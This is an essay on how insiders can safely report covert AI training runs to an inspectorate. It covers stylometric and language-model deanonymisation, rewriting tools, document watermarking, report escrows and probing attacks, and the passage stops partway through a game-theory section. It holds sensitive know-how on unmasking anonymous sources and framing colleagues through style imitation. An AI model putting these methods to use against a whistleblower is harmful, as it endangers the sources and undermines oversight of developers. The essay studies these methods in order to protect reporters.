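Until recently, OpenAI's internal secrets may have had large anonymity sets. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, former and current staff have complained for years that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. In August 2026 an executive reportedly moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure. The company has good reasons to do this, since foreign governments want to steal AI technology. But restricting access also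 shrinks anonymity sets, which tends to make whistleblowers easier to identify, even if nobody at the company intends it.

There is less evidence about how AI companies treat people who report to an authority. In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports, and published its whistleblowing policy that October. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that the company's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the allegations. By late 2025, Anthropic was preparing to publish a policy too, and California had passed a law, SB 53, that extended whistleblower protection to some AI company staff. Another company sent AIWI, a group that helps AI insiders, a cease-and-desist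 letter over the group's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

A company has less information for identifying an insider who goes to an authority than one who goes to a journalist. The security team can search for every sentence of a published story, whereas a regulator can keep the insider's report to itself. But if the regulator asks the company about one particular project, the security team can search for that project and find out who had access to its files.

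## Can a report be stripped of identifying detail and still be useful?

Writing style and facts can each identify the author of a report. Software can change the style without much harm to the report, but the facts are the reason for sending it. In the vaguest version of their story about the company sink, Staufer and colleagues write that somebody "poured a liquid into a recepticle on some date". Every employee fits that description, and neither the company nor a court could use it. It may still identify its author, because "recepticle" could be a mistake that one employee often makes. It also mentions the date before the place, which the researchers think could point to a German or Dutch speaker.

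### How writing style identifies people

Authorship attribution means working out who most likely wrote a text, usually from a list of candidates. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists features that can help, such as average sentence length, the amount of punctuation, the number of common words like "the" and the share of words that appear only once. An investigator measures these features in the anonymous text and in each candidate's known writing, then looks for the closest match. Older methods usually needed a program trained on samples from every candidate. Language models can now attempt the task when prompted, sometimes without any samples.

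*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the author of a single text without a list of candidates or web access. The texts included 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML, a machine-learning conference, by 3,342 reviewers whose names had never become public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55 percent of the time. It also gave the right username for 31 percent of recent Reddit comments. On texts from public sources, it was right 87 percent of the time when it claimed at least 25 percent confidence, so an investigator could ignore its less confident guesses.

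These results depend heavily on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people whose names it rated as unfamiliar, but 76 percent of those by people it rated as most familiar. An engineer who has never published would therefore be hard to name from the text alone. But many of the people who could run a covert training project have probably published papers, and they work in the same field as the ICML reviewers.

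Longer texts are also easier to trace to their writers. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of four out of 29 stories shorter than 500 words, and 13 out of 30 longer than 4,000 words. A tip to an inspectorate is probably closer in length to the shorter stories.

A model can identify a writer partly from the subject, even when it seems to be recognising style. Desai and colleagues gave another model, Claude Opus 5.5, five keywords from each of 34 recent papers and asked it to name two researchers who worked on that problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12 percent of the time. With the title and abstract, it did so 53 percent of the time. When it had the full text and was asked who wrote it, it did so 76 percent of the time.

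### Why five colleagues are easier to tell apart than strangers

Managers who investigate a report from a team of five already have a list of suspects and probably years of their e-mails. Zhang and Zhang's experiments suggest how much this helps. They had GPT-4.1 list twenty possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles, using web search and what it had learned in training. The real author was on the list only 1.2 percent of the time. When they added a database of journalists' earlier articles, that rose to 78.1 percent.

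A clue that is nearly useless against strangers can also be decisive in a small team. Suppose the source has an unusual way of writing dates that one engineer in fifty shares. Among 10,000 strangers, about 200 would write dates that way. Among her four colleagues, the chance that nobody else does is

0.98⁴ ≈ 92%

Samples of each suspect's writing make the comparison possible. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, describes a test in which a model correctly matched film reviews and blog posts to one of ten authors about 85 percent of the time, after seeing one sample from each author. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026) gave small models only a list of anonymous author labels. With 15 candidates, the best model was right 8 percent of the time, barely more than the 7 percent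 expected from guessing.

Even with an 85 percent success rate, about one accusation in seven would be wrong, and colleagues may be harder to tell apart than bloggers. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models a paper's title and abstract and the names of five possible authors. One model chose correctly 42 percent of the time. Graduate researchers did so 11 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, so they are a poor standard of comparison. In a harder version, the other four candidates worked on very similar problems. The model's shortlists then averaged 2.8 names and included the real author about 51 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for random shortlists of that length.

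The topic of a report is therefore unlikely to distinguish between five colleagues who all work on the same project. Managers would have to rely on writing habits, and a short tip contains few of them. Someone could also mislead managers deliberately by using a model to make a report sound like a colleague, who might then be blamed for it. Desai and colleagues prompted Opus 5.5 to imitate Reddit users, giving it only a username and the name of a forum. For 74 of the 166 users who were very familiar to the model and whom it could identify from their real comments, it attributed at least one of its own imitations to the user being imitated.

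### How the rewriting tool works

Staufer and colleagues built a tool that helps whistleblowers remove both kinds of clue before they send a report.

1. The software rates the risk of individual words and marks them in colour. Names of people, places and organisations start as high risk, along with exact dates and sums of money. Other proper nouns, misspellings and words that are surprising in context start as medium risk. Ordinary nouns, adjectives and adverbs get the lowest rating.
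2. The user changes any rating she disagrees with, because she knows things about her workplace that the software doesn't.
3. The software makes risky words less specific or removes them. A medium-risk "car" becomes a "vehicle". A high-risk name becomes "certain person", and "he" becomes "somebody".
4. A language model that the researchers trained to paraphrase turns the resulting fragments into fluent, neutral sentences. For some medium-risk words, the software stops the model from using either the original word or its synonyms, so that it has to find another way to make the point.
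5. The user reads the result and edits it.

The second step is the most important for an insider in a small team. In the invented example, only three people know the most revealing fact in Clara's report, that the developer falsified its declaration. "False" is an adjective and "declaration" is an ordinary noun, so the software would give both words its lowest rating. It would mark the start date in red, even though nine people know it. Clara could correct the ratings only if she realised how few people knew about the false declaration.

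### What the tests found

Staufer and colleagues used film reviews by 62 people to test how well the tool hides style. Attribution software identified the author of an original review 98.81 percent of the time. After the tool rewrote the reviews at its best setting, the software was right 31.22 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right only 1.6 percent of the time, so the rewritten reviews still contained a good deal of each author's style.

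The researchers also report that the tool preserved up to 73.1 percent of the meaning, but that figure comes from a different setting, with a smaller model that changed the text less, so a user can't have both results at once. The figure also measures how similar two texts are overall, not how many facts survive. Changing "14 March" to "15 March" could ruin a report but would probably make little difference to the score.

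This kind of error is a real risk. When the researchers ran the tool on 127 court cases, the rewrites contained an average of about five names, numbers or other specific details not in the original. About 20 percent of the rewrites had new dates, and 4.7 percent named people unrelated to the original text. If Clara missed an invented date, the inspected party could use it to discredit everything else she wrote. The tool removed 93 percent of the indirect identifiers but only 53 percent of the direct ones, partly because the language model put some names back with slightly different spellings.

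A third test used a real whistleblower's testimony. Replacing "thousands of hours" with "considerable time" was sensible, but the tool also changed "gray hairs" to "grey body covering". It replaced "DOJ Tax", the whistleblower's name for a government office, with "proper noun", so the text no longer showed that this office had made the decision.

The test on film reviews used the software's default ratings, so it doesn't measure how much a user's judgement would help. Staufer and colleagues had not yet tried the tool with real users.

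### What newer rewriting tools have changed

Newer tools are tailored more closely to a particular writer's habits. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) use a language model to describe an author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation from five samples, then rewrite a text without those habits. Their model has only three billion parameters, so a source could probably run it on her own laptop instead of sending her report to an online service. Desai and colleagues simply asked a much larger model to make the author's style harder to recognise.

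| Test | Candidates | Success before rewriting | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Staufer and colleagues) | 62 | 99% | 31% |
| Blog posts (Khan and colleagues) | 10 | 66 | 26 |
| Google reviews (Khan and colleagues) | 9 | 77 | 21 |
| Unpublished peer reviews (Desai and colleagues) | No list given | 41% | 15% |
| Research papers (Desai and colleagues) | No list given | 35% | 31% |

The figures without percent signs are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and reflect both missed authors and false accusations. The tests used different texts and attackers, so the table can't show which tool is best.

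Khan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the rewriting and trains on rewritten texts. On the Google reviews, this raised the attacker's score from 21 to 35. Managers could similarly run their employees' e-mails through the same tool and compare the results with the report.

Stronger methods can make a text useless. Some tools randomly change the wording, which gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy. At the strictest setting Khan and colleagues tried, the attacker's score on the blog posts fell to 7, but a standard measure of how unnatural a text is rose from 41 to 8,770.

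Rewriting hardly protected the research papers, because a paper's subject survives any change of style. Other researchers have therefore tried removing identifying facts as well. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) warns that deleting names and other obvious identifiers leaves subtler clues in place. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested this on invented interviews based on real people. It masked the names in a sample of interviews that AI models with web search could identify, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3 percent of the sample. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, but an insider who did that would also mislead the inspectorate.

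Li, Wen and Li (2026) had more success with AURA, a tool they describe in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*. A model with web search first looks for details that could identify the speaker. Other models then mask the risky passages, write several less specific replacements and choose the version that reveals least. They tested AURA on 53 real interviews. Web-searching models identified zero to seven of the people after AURA rewrote their interviews, compared with 26 to 40 after ordinary software removed the names. AURA kept 72 to 76 percent of the information the researchers considered useful for analysing the interviews.

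These results are encouraging for people who publish interviews, but they don't carry over well to a covert project. AURA's attackers search the public web, which has no information about who knows the start date of a secret training run. The project's managers have that information in their access lists. AURA could therefore leave in a detail that means nothing to a stranger but lets the managers narrow the source to three people.

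### How much detail does an inspectorate need?

A report can easily do without facts about its author. An advice group for whistleblowers confirmed to Staufer and colleagues that reports often contain unnecessary personal details. Some facts about the wrongdoing are unnecessary too. If a report describes a manager pouring something down a sink, the shape of the sink probably makes no legal difference, but the substance may matter.

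To see what this means for Clara, suppose country X has 200 data centres that could host the forbidden run, 25 of them in the north. The inspectorate can visit ten. Sixty people know about the project, and forty of them know it is in the north.

| What the tip reveals | People who fit | What the inspectorate could do | Chance that ten visits include the right site |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prohibited run exists in country X | 60 | Study satellite images and look for other sources | 5% |
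| The run is at a data centre in the north | 40 | Concentrate on 25 sites | 40% |
| The run began on 14 March in a named building, and the developer hides it by declaring the work as ordinary customer service | 3 | Go straight to the building and ask about that work | 100% |

The first tip protects Clara best, but it is nearly useless because an inspectorate might already suspect that much and a crank could have written it. The third tip is excellent evidence, but it leaves only Ana, Ben and Clara as suspects.

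A tip that gave only the building could have come from any of 22 people and would still lead inspectors to the right site. Adding the date and the false declaration reduces the number of suspects to three without making the site easier to find.

The inspectorate could also confirm some of these facts itself. It already has the developer's declaration, so inspectors who find out what the chips are doing will know the declaration is false. They could count the chips on site. Power records might show roughly when the run started, if the agreement lets inspectors see them. The building is much harder to find without help, so its location is the detail most worth the loss of anonymity.

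At a declared site, however, an address may not be enough. Inspectors who don't know that the customer service is a cover story might see what looks like an ordinary data centre and leave. A fact known to only three people may then be the one that makes the inspection succeed.

A bare address may also be too little to justify a challenge inspection, since a government would probably object to one based on a single unexplained sentence. Clara could start with the building and add the rest only if the inspectorate needed it, because she can't take back a fact once she has disclosed it.

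The inspectorate could tell potential sources in advance what it can check for itself. It could also offer a form with separate boxes for the place, the type of breach and the approximate period. Short answers in a form would reveal less of a person's writing style than a letter and leave less room for phrases like "after our group meeting".

### Why documents are riskier than statements

Clara might prefer to send the false declaration itself, or an internal message that proves it is false, because a document is harder to dismiss than her word. But opening, printing or copying a file often leaves a record, which remembering a fact does not, and the people who handled that file may be far fewer than those who know what it says. When the NSA looked for the source of Reality Winner's leak, it started with the six people who had printed the report.

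The organisation may also have given each recipient a slightly different copy. The difference could be in the spacing, the wording or a figure. If each difference has two possible forms, n differences are enough to mark 2ⁿ copies:

2³ = 8 and 2⁶ = 64

Three small differences are therefore enough to give everyone on a team of five a unique copy, and six are enough for the whole project of sixty. If the managers later see the leaked copy, they can tell whose it was, no matter how many other people received the document.

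A summary in Clara's own words would remove marks in the spacing or phrasing, but not in the facts. If her copy gave the number of chips as 5,120 and everyone else's gave 5,130, repeating the number would identify her copy. She probably couldn't tell that the number was a mark unless she saw somebody else's copy. Marks can also lead managers to the wrong person, because they identify the copy, not who leaked it. If Ben left his copy on a printer and Dan sent it to the inspectorate, the managers would blame Ben.

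Program code can also reveal who wrote it. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025), a language model identified who wrote a program with 85.5 to 88.5 percent accuracy, given one to three samples of each candidate's code. An engineer who sends her own code as evidence could be identifiable even if hundreds of people had access to it.

An inspectorate can reduce these risks by using a document only to decide where to look. If it then collects its own evidence at the site, it may never have to show the document to anyone. If it must describe the document, general terms are safer than visible redactions. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024) warns that obvious redactions draw attention to how sensitive a text is.

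### Would the inspectorate still believe a rewritten report?

An inspectorate will also receive mistaken reports, hoaxes and perhaps false reports that one state has planted about another. Precise details and the project's own jargon help inspectors recognise a real insider, and a rewriting tool is likely to remove both. "DOJ Tax" wasn't an official abbreviation, so Staufer and colleagues treated it as a clue to the author's identity. An investigator who knew the office might have taken the same phrase as a sign that the witness was genuine.

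Replacing pronouns can do more damage. "I saw the falsified declaration" is a witness's statement, whereas "somebody saw the falsified declaration" could be a rumour. If the tool removes the "I", the inspectorate can't tell how Clara knows what she is reporting, but leaving it in reveals that she is one of the people who have seen the document.

A report rewritten by a language model may also look as if a model invented it. Desai and colleagues found that current models can often tell whether the ideas in AI-written text came from a person. In one sample of texts that people had thought up and AI had written or edited, Fable 5.2 recognised the AI prose in 81 percent of cases and correctly credited the ideas to a person in 99 percent. The sample included essays, news and fiction, so the figures may be different for tips. The test also would not expose a person who made up a report and then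 had a model rewrite it, because the ideas would still be human.

The inspectorate could instead ask for a fact that hundreds of employees know but outsiders couldn't, such as the layout of the canteen. Clara's answer would show that she has been inside the site, and she would lose little anonymity by giving it. But it wouldn't show that she knows anything about the training run. To show that, she would have to give a fact about the run itself, which far fewer people know.

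## Does it help to wait, or to hold reports until several match?

Clara could wait to report until the managers would no longer connect her report with a recent event, or until more people know the same facts. She could also ask someone to hold it until a colleague sends a similar one, so that she doesn't have to speak alone. Both options take time, which she may not have if the training run is short.

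### What an insider can gain by waiting

Suppose that Ana and Ben have known about the false declaration since January, and that Clara finds out on 1 May. If people who report tend to do so soon after they learn of a breach, a report on 3 May will point to Clara. For example, each of the three might have a 10 percent chance of reporting in the first week after finding out and a 1 percent chance in any later week. If the managers have no other clues, Clara's probability of being the source is

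0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 83%

By July the secret is no longer new to her, and a report then would make her, Ana and Ben equally likely to be the source, at 33 percent each.

A short random delay would probably help less. In *Information Escrows*, an article mainly about sexual harassment complaints, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) discuss waiting a random time before telling the accused about a complaint. They warn that a harasser might still guess that it came from the person he harassed most recently. Similarly, managers who expect sources to wait a few weeks would still suspect Clara if nobody else had learned about the declaration since January.

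Waiting can also enlarge the group of possible suspects, because anyone who learns a fact before the report arrives could have reported it. Suppose that in June the managers tell twelve more employees about the false declaration, so that everyone will give inspectors the same story. A report in July could then have come from any of 15 people instead of three.

The twelve newcomers help hide Clara only if her report sticks to what they also know. If she adds that an early draft of the declaration used a different cover story, and only she, Ana and Ben saw that draft, then only those three could have written the report. She would have to leave out every detail from before June, and she may not know exactly what the managers told the newcomers.

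Staff turnover has a similar effect, because people who leave a project still remember it. If a team of six replaces one member every two months, twelve people will have belonged to it after a year. A report that gives only the location of the chips could have come from any of the twelve. But if it also describes the first week of the run, it probably came from one of the original six, and if it describes last week, from a current member.

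A covert project may keep the same members throughout. Its managers have little reason to let twelve more people in, and a state might not allow its engineers to leave until the run is over. If all six members of such a team learned everything at the same meeting, waiting does not help Clara.

### How much time does a training run leave?

A warning that arrives after a run has ended can't stop it. The length of a run, T, depends on the number of operations it needs, F, the number of chips, N, and the number of useful operations each chip performs per second, r:

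T = F / (N × r)

Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, around 40 percent of its peak speed. The table shows how long a run would take to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, and ten times that limit.

| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | about 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

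Newer chips would shorten all these times. For comparison, at the speed assumed here, the 54 days of Meta's Llama 3.1 run mentioned earlier come to about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

If Clara learns about the run on day s, waits d days, and the inspectorate then needs i days to arrange an inspection, her report can stop the run only if

s + d + i < T

Suppose Clara finds out about the run on day 60 and waits another 60 days to report it, and the inspectorate then takes 45 days to send inspectors. They arrive on day 165. If the project is using 1,000 chips to reach 10²⁵ operations, the run still has 124 days left. With 10,000 chips, it would have ended a month before Clara heard about it.

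A run on a small cluster leaves the most time to wait but needs the fewest staff, so few new people are likely to learn the secret in that time. On a large cluster, dozens of people might learn it within weeks, but the run might be over by then.

A late report could still lead to sanctions or prevent the next run, and an undeclared cluster remains a breach for as long as it exists. But a trained model is a set of files that somebody can copy, and inspectors who arrive after the run may never know whether they have found every copy. An insider who learns about the plans while the project is still buying chips or preparing data has much more time to wait before reporting.

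### How a report escrow works

A report escrow keeps a report sealed until a condition is met, usually the arrival of a second matching report. Ayres and Unkovic proposed it for people who would support someone else's accusation but don't want to make the first one. Economists compare this situation to penguins at the edge of the ice, who want fish but wait for another penguin to dive first because there may be a killer whale in the water.

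With an escrow, a victim of harassment can file a complaint with instructions to forward it only if somebody else accuses the same person. When she files, she doesn't know whether hers is the first complaint or the one that triggers forwarding. Matching complaints are also more convincing this way, because people who don't know about each other's complaints can't copy them, unless they secretly agreed on a story beforehand.

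Ayres and Unkovic considered a service that would compare only the names of the accused, without reading the complaints. They tentatively rejected it because they want staff to be able to refuse complaints made in bad faith. Staff would also have to judge whether two complaints are similar enough to match. One student might say that a professor demanded sex in return for a good grade, and another might say that he told inappropriate jokes in lectures. If the service forwarded both, the first student would be almost as alone as if she had complained directly.

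A covert project would make matching even harder. An electrician might report an undeclared building, while an engineer reports a forbidden training run without knowing where the chips are. Their reports concern the same breach but may share no facts, especially if managers have divided the project into compartments. The inspectorate could treat any two reports about the same developer as a match, but then it would sometimes pair a serious warning with an unrelated complaint.

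No allegation escrow of this kind was operating when Ayres and Unkovic wrote, so their evidence comes from a simulation. Its main assumptions came from informally asking professors and students what victims would do. With a trigger of two complaints, nearly 75 percent of sealed complaints were never matched, and with a trigger of three, 97.1 percent were never matched. Matches were less likely when a professor had harassed fewer students. When he had harassed two, 86 percent of sealed complaints stayed sealed, compared with 64 percent when he had harassed four.

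Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault at American universities, lets a student choose to have her report released only if somebody else names the same attacker. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) says that 13 universities with over 100,000 students were using it. Students who visited their university's Callisto website were five times as likely to report an assault as those who didn't, and the average time before a student reported fell from 11 months to four.

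These figures are encouraging, but Callisto may not have caused the whole difference, because students who look up a reporting website may already be more willing to report. Even four months would be too long for many of the runs in the table above. Callisto also depended on a single organisation to keep the names and reports secret. That might be acceptable to a student accusing another student, but a state looking for the source of a leak could put much more pressure on the organisation, or break into its computers.

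### Escrows that no single organisation can open

Arun and colleagues designed an escrow for accusers who face a powerful opponent, including an employer or a government. Several independent organisations run it together. The software splits each report, along with the accuser's identity, into shares, and anyone who obtains fewer than half the shares learns nothing about the accuser, the accused or the allegation. For a treaty, organisations in rival countries could each hold a share, so no single government could open a report about itself.

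Each accuser also chooses how many matching reports there must be before hers opens. Suppose three people accuse the same employer and choose thresholds of two, three and five. Nothing opens, because three reports are too few for the person who chose five. Without hers, there are only two, which is too few for the person who chose three, and that leaves the person who chose two with only her own. If a fourth person then files with a threshold of three, the reports with thresholds of two, three and three open together, and the one with a threshold of five stays sealed.

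When reports open, a designated authority receives the full text and the accusers' real names. An insider who never wants the inspectorate to learn her identity therefore couldn't use this design. Users must prove their identity and register beforehand so that the names are reliable. Arun and colleagues suggest that a company could ask everyone to register on joining, because somebody who registers just after an incident would attract suspicion. The organisations also file dummy reports at random times so that the timing of a real one reveals less.

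A covert project wouldn't enrol its staff voluntarily. But a treaty could require every AI developer to register its employees with the escrow, so many people who later joined a covert project would already have an account. Arun and colleagues tested only a prototype, so nobody knows how many people would use the escrow.

Psst, a non-profit that helps whistleblowers, runs a safe that is closer to what an AI insider might need. In 2025 Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab worked with Psst on new technology for the safe. According to the lab's Nora Trapp, a whistleblower's device encrypts her report so that only the intended recipient, such as Psst or a journalist, can read it. The software then splits the encrypted report among independent servers. When enough servers agree that reports match, they send their pieces to the recipient, who can combine them and decrypt the report.

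Reports match if they concern the same organisation and the same subject, such as fraud at a particular company. The recipient decides whether two are enough or whether to wait for more. Ed Pierson, a Boeing whistleblower who sits on Psst's board, thinks such a safe might have exposed the company's problems sooner. But Boeing is a very large company, where many employees might have noticed the same problem independently.

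The lab also built ways for users to show that they work for an organisation without giving their names. In one, the software makes up a grocery list, and the employee e-mails it from her work address to her personal one. The employer's mail server automatically signs the message, which lets her prove that she controls a work account. This is a clever idea for a company where people often send themselves reminders, but in a secret team of six, a manager who knows the trick could look through six mailboxes for grocery lists. Trapp describes working prototypes but gives no figures on how many people have used them or how many reports have matched.

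### Why small teams lose most

Suppose that each person who knows about a covert project independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report follows from the formula given earlier. To find the chance of at least two, subtract the probability of exactly one:

1 − 0.9ⁿ − n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

The last column of the table shows how likely each person would have to be to report for two reports to become as likely as one report was when each person's chance of reporting was 10 percent.

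| Knowers | At least one report | At least two reports | Willingness needed to make up the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 3% | 34% |
| 6 | 47% | 11% | 25% |
| 20 | 88% | 61% | 17% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 98.6% | 13% |

Waiting for a second report hardly reduces the inspectorate's chance of a warning when sixty people know, but cuts it by about three quarters when six know. In the team of six, requiring a third report would reduce the chance to under 2 percent. An escrow could still give that team's inspectorate a better chance than acting on a single report would, if it made each member two and a half times as willing to report. That isn't absurd, given the figures for Callisto, but nobody has shown that an escrow has such an effect on people who fear their own government.

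A team of six may also be too small to meet the thresholds that would make people feel safe. Arun and colleagues suggest that someone accusing an employer or a government might want fifty supporters, or even 5,000, because having one or two may be little better than being alone.

Team members may influence each other, so an escrow could quickly receive enough matching reports to release them, or it could release none. If it released none, the inspectorate could not tell a loyal team from one in which a single report was waiting for a match.

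Even when a second report comes, waiting for it may take up much of the run. If two people report at independent random times during a 90-day run, the first report arrives on day 30 on average, and the second on day 60. An inspectorate that needs 45 days to arrange a visit could stop the run if it started on day 30, but not if it waited until day 60.

### Planted reports and double exposure

A manager could file a false report about his own project to find out whether a real one is waiting. Arun and colleagues call this a probing attack and say that all allegation escrows are fundamentally vulnerable to it. If the threshold is two and Clara has already filed, the manager's report opens hers. She wanted to report alongside a colleague, but she has in effect reported alone, because the only matching report is the manager's.

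What the manager learns depends on who receives the opened reports. Ayres and Unkovic considered a design in which the service would introduce the matched accusers to each other. In a covert project, this could reveal Clara's name to her manager. They prefer sending matched complaints straight to the authorities, partly because this gives people less reason to file false ones. The manager would then learn of a report only if the inspectorate contacted him or sent inspectors. That might still give him time to move the chips or question his staff.

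Ayres and Unkovic would also make people wait a year or two before withdrawing a complaint, so that nobody could file one just to see what happened. Arun and colleagues rely on real names and laws against false reports. These rules might deter a university professor, but a state that runs a covert project won't prosecute an engineer for filing a false report on its orders. A higher threshold doesn't help much either, because if five of the six engineers are loyal, managers can order all five to file.

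Planting reports is risky for the managers, though. To match Clara's report, a planted one must accuse the project of the same breach, so the inspectorate would have two reports that seem to confirm each other. If inspectors arrived quickly, the managers would have caused the inspection they wanted to avoid. The trick therefore seems most useful to a project that could hide its work before inspectors arrived.

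Two genuine reports can also put both authors in more danger. A second person's report raises each person's chance of being a source from 33 to 67 percent in a group of three, and from 17 to 33 percent in a team of six.

This could change what managers do. In the earlier example, removing a source was worth 4 units to the company and each dismissal cost 1. Dismissing all six engineers to remove one source would lose it

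6 − 4 = 2 units

If there are two sources and removing each is worth 4 units, dismissing everyone would gain it

(2 × 4) − 6 = 2 units

A second report could therefore cause the whole team to lose their jobs when a single report would not have. The managers might not even need to see the reports. If they know that the inspectorate always waits for two, and they can think of no other reason for an inspection, they can infer from the inspectors' arrival that at least two people made reports.

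### When pooled accusations lose their value as evidence

In Pei and Strulovici's (2020) model in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, two accusations can be no better evidence than one, because the rule for combining accusations changes how offenders and witnesses behave.

In the simplest version, an offender has two opportunities to break the law, and a different witness observes each one. The witnesses decide separately whether to accuse him. Each prefers to see a guilty person punished but may also have a private grudge or loyalty. Accusing him is worse for a witness if he is acquitted, because he can then retaliate. A judge sees the accusations and convicts if it is likely enough that the offender committed at least one offence, even if nobody can say which.

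When the punishment is severe, the judge convicts only if both witnesses accuse. If one accusation were sometimes enough, two would always be enough, since each makes guilt more likely. The risk of conviction would then be so great that nobody would ever offend. But a judge who knew this would have no reason to believe any accusation, so one accusation could not be enough.

The offender knows that a single accusation isn't enough to convict him, so he commits at most one offence. A witness who saw an offence can therefore infer that the other witness probably saw nothing and may stay silent. She becomes less willing to accuse, because accusing alone would expose her to retaliation. A witness who saw nothing thinks it more likely that the other witness saw an offence. If she has a grudge, she becomes more willing to accuse falsely, because she expects support.

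Pei and Strulovici measure the value of the accusations as evidence with the ratio

P(accusations | guilty) / P(accusations | innocent)

A pattern of accusations is strong evidence if guilty people face it 30 percent of the time and innocent people face it 3 percent of the time, a ratio of ten. It is nearly worthless if the figures are 30 and 29 percent. In the model, this ratio approaches one as the punishment becomes more severe, and the chance that the offender commits an offence rises towards the level of certainty the judge requires. Adding witnesses, each with a separate offence to observe, makes the accusations less informative as a whole.

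An escrow might solve this by protecting people whose accusations find no match. Pei and Strulovici discuss this idea, naming Callisto as an example in a May 2020 draft. They argue that letting people accuse without risk would replace the problem of missing true accusations with the problem of false ones. In their model, a small risk of retaliation is useful because it discourages people with a grudge more than people who saw something. This point seems less relevant to a covert project, where the risk is large and would remain if the escrow leaked.

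The model also doesn't fit a single training run that everyone on the team can see. It assumes that witnesses see separate offences, so one who saw something expects the other to have seen nothing. But if Clara knows about the run, she can be fairly sure that Ana and Ben do too. Pei and Strulovici find that when witnesses tend to see the same thing, the effect reverses, and the wish for support makes true accusations more likely and false ones less likely.

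It fits better if a developer commits several breaches in separate compartments. One team might know about undeclared chips and another about falsified safety tests. But if the inspectorate acts only when two reports name the same developer, managers could commit one breach at a time and let only one loyal team know. An engineer who discovered the breach would have little reason to expect anyone else to report it.

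Pei and Strulovici (2021), in a later version of the paper, work out when it is better to require both accusations. Requiring both prevents the offender from committing two offences but makes it more likely that he commits one. The alternative is to let one accusation carry half the weight of two. Let π be the largest share of convictions that the authority is willing to get wrong, and let R measure how truthful witnesses are, so that it rises as fewer of them are inclined to lie. Giving weight to single accusations is better if

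R > 1 + (1 − π) / 2π

An authority that accepts 5 percent wrongful convictions should do this only if R is above 10.5. If it accepts 50 percent, R only has to be above 1.5. The model is about convictions, but an unnecessary inspection does far less harm than a wrongful conviction, so an inspectorate can tolerate many more mistakes. This suggests the inspectorate should be willing to inspect after a single credible report, even if the treaty's members want more evidence before imposing sanctions.

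### Does it help that nobody has to speak first?

Supporters of escrows can reply that the 47 percent chance of a single report from a team of six assumes somebody is willing to report first. If nobody is, the real chance is zero, and even a rarely opened escrow would be an improvement. A sealed report also preserves what its author knew at the time, and writing it may give her the courage to report directly later.

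Ayres and Unkovic meant an escrow to supplement direct complaints, so anyone could still complain directly, and anyone with a sealed complaint could have it released at any time. In their main simulation, 10 percent of victims complain directly if there is no escrow. If there is one, 5 percent of those victims file sealed complaints instead, as do 15 percent of those who would have kept silent. As a result, 9.5 percent of all victims complain directly and 14 percent file sealed complaints.

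The table applies these guesses to teams of different sizes. The third column assumes that the inspectorate acts on one direct report or two sealed ones. The last column assumes that just as many people come forward, but that the inspectorate always waits for two reports.

| Knowers | No escrow | Escrow is optional | Inspectorate always waits for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 31% | 14% |
| 6 | 47% | 58% | 43% |
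| 20 | 88% | 98% | 97% |

An optional escrow improves the inspectorate's chances in every row. An escrow that always waits for two reports lowers them in both small teams, even though more than twice as many people are willing to come forward.

The benefit of an optional escrow depends on how many people use it instead of reporting directly. If half of the direct reporters switched, the chance for a team of six would fall from 58 to 51 percent, which is still better than having no escrow. For a team of three it would fall to 23 percent, which is worse than having none. Ayres and Unkovic found the same pattern when 70 percent of victims were willing to complain directly. Adding an escrow then reduced the share of harassers who faced an investigation from 94.6 to 93.8 percent.

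An escrow also addresses only some of the reasons people keep quiet. A student who accuses a professor may mainly fear that nobody will believe her, and a second accusation helps a great deal with that. Clara may have the same worry, particularly if her evidence is thin. But if she is silent because her managers have only three people to suspect, they will still have the same three suspects after Ben files a matching report.

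If Clara uses an escrow, she could set a date on which her report opens whether or not another report has matched it, so that it doesn't stay sealed until the run is over. However, she would have to estimate when the run will end, and if nobody else had reported by her date, she would be the only person reporting.

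## Does an inspection reveal that someone reported?

Clara may decide against an escrow and report directly. If the inspectorate visits only sites that someone has reported, her managers will know when inspectors arrive that somebody reported the site, even if they never see the report.

An inspectorate can make an inspection weaker evidence of a report by deliberately adding randomness to its choice of sites, which is called garbling. If it regularly visits sites that nobody has reported, an inspection no longer proves that there is a source. The managers of a team of six would have to consider that none of the six reported anything. The drawback is that inspectors spend time at sites where nothing is wrong.

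### How threats can silence a witness

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, analyse this problem as a game with three players. An authority wants to stop wrongdoing but cannot see it. A potential wrongdoer decides whether to break the rules, and a witness sees what he does. They move in this order:

1. The authority announces how likely it is to inspect after a report, and how likely it is to inspect without one.
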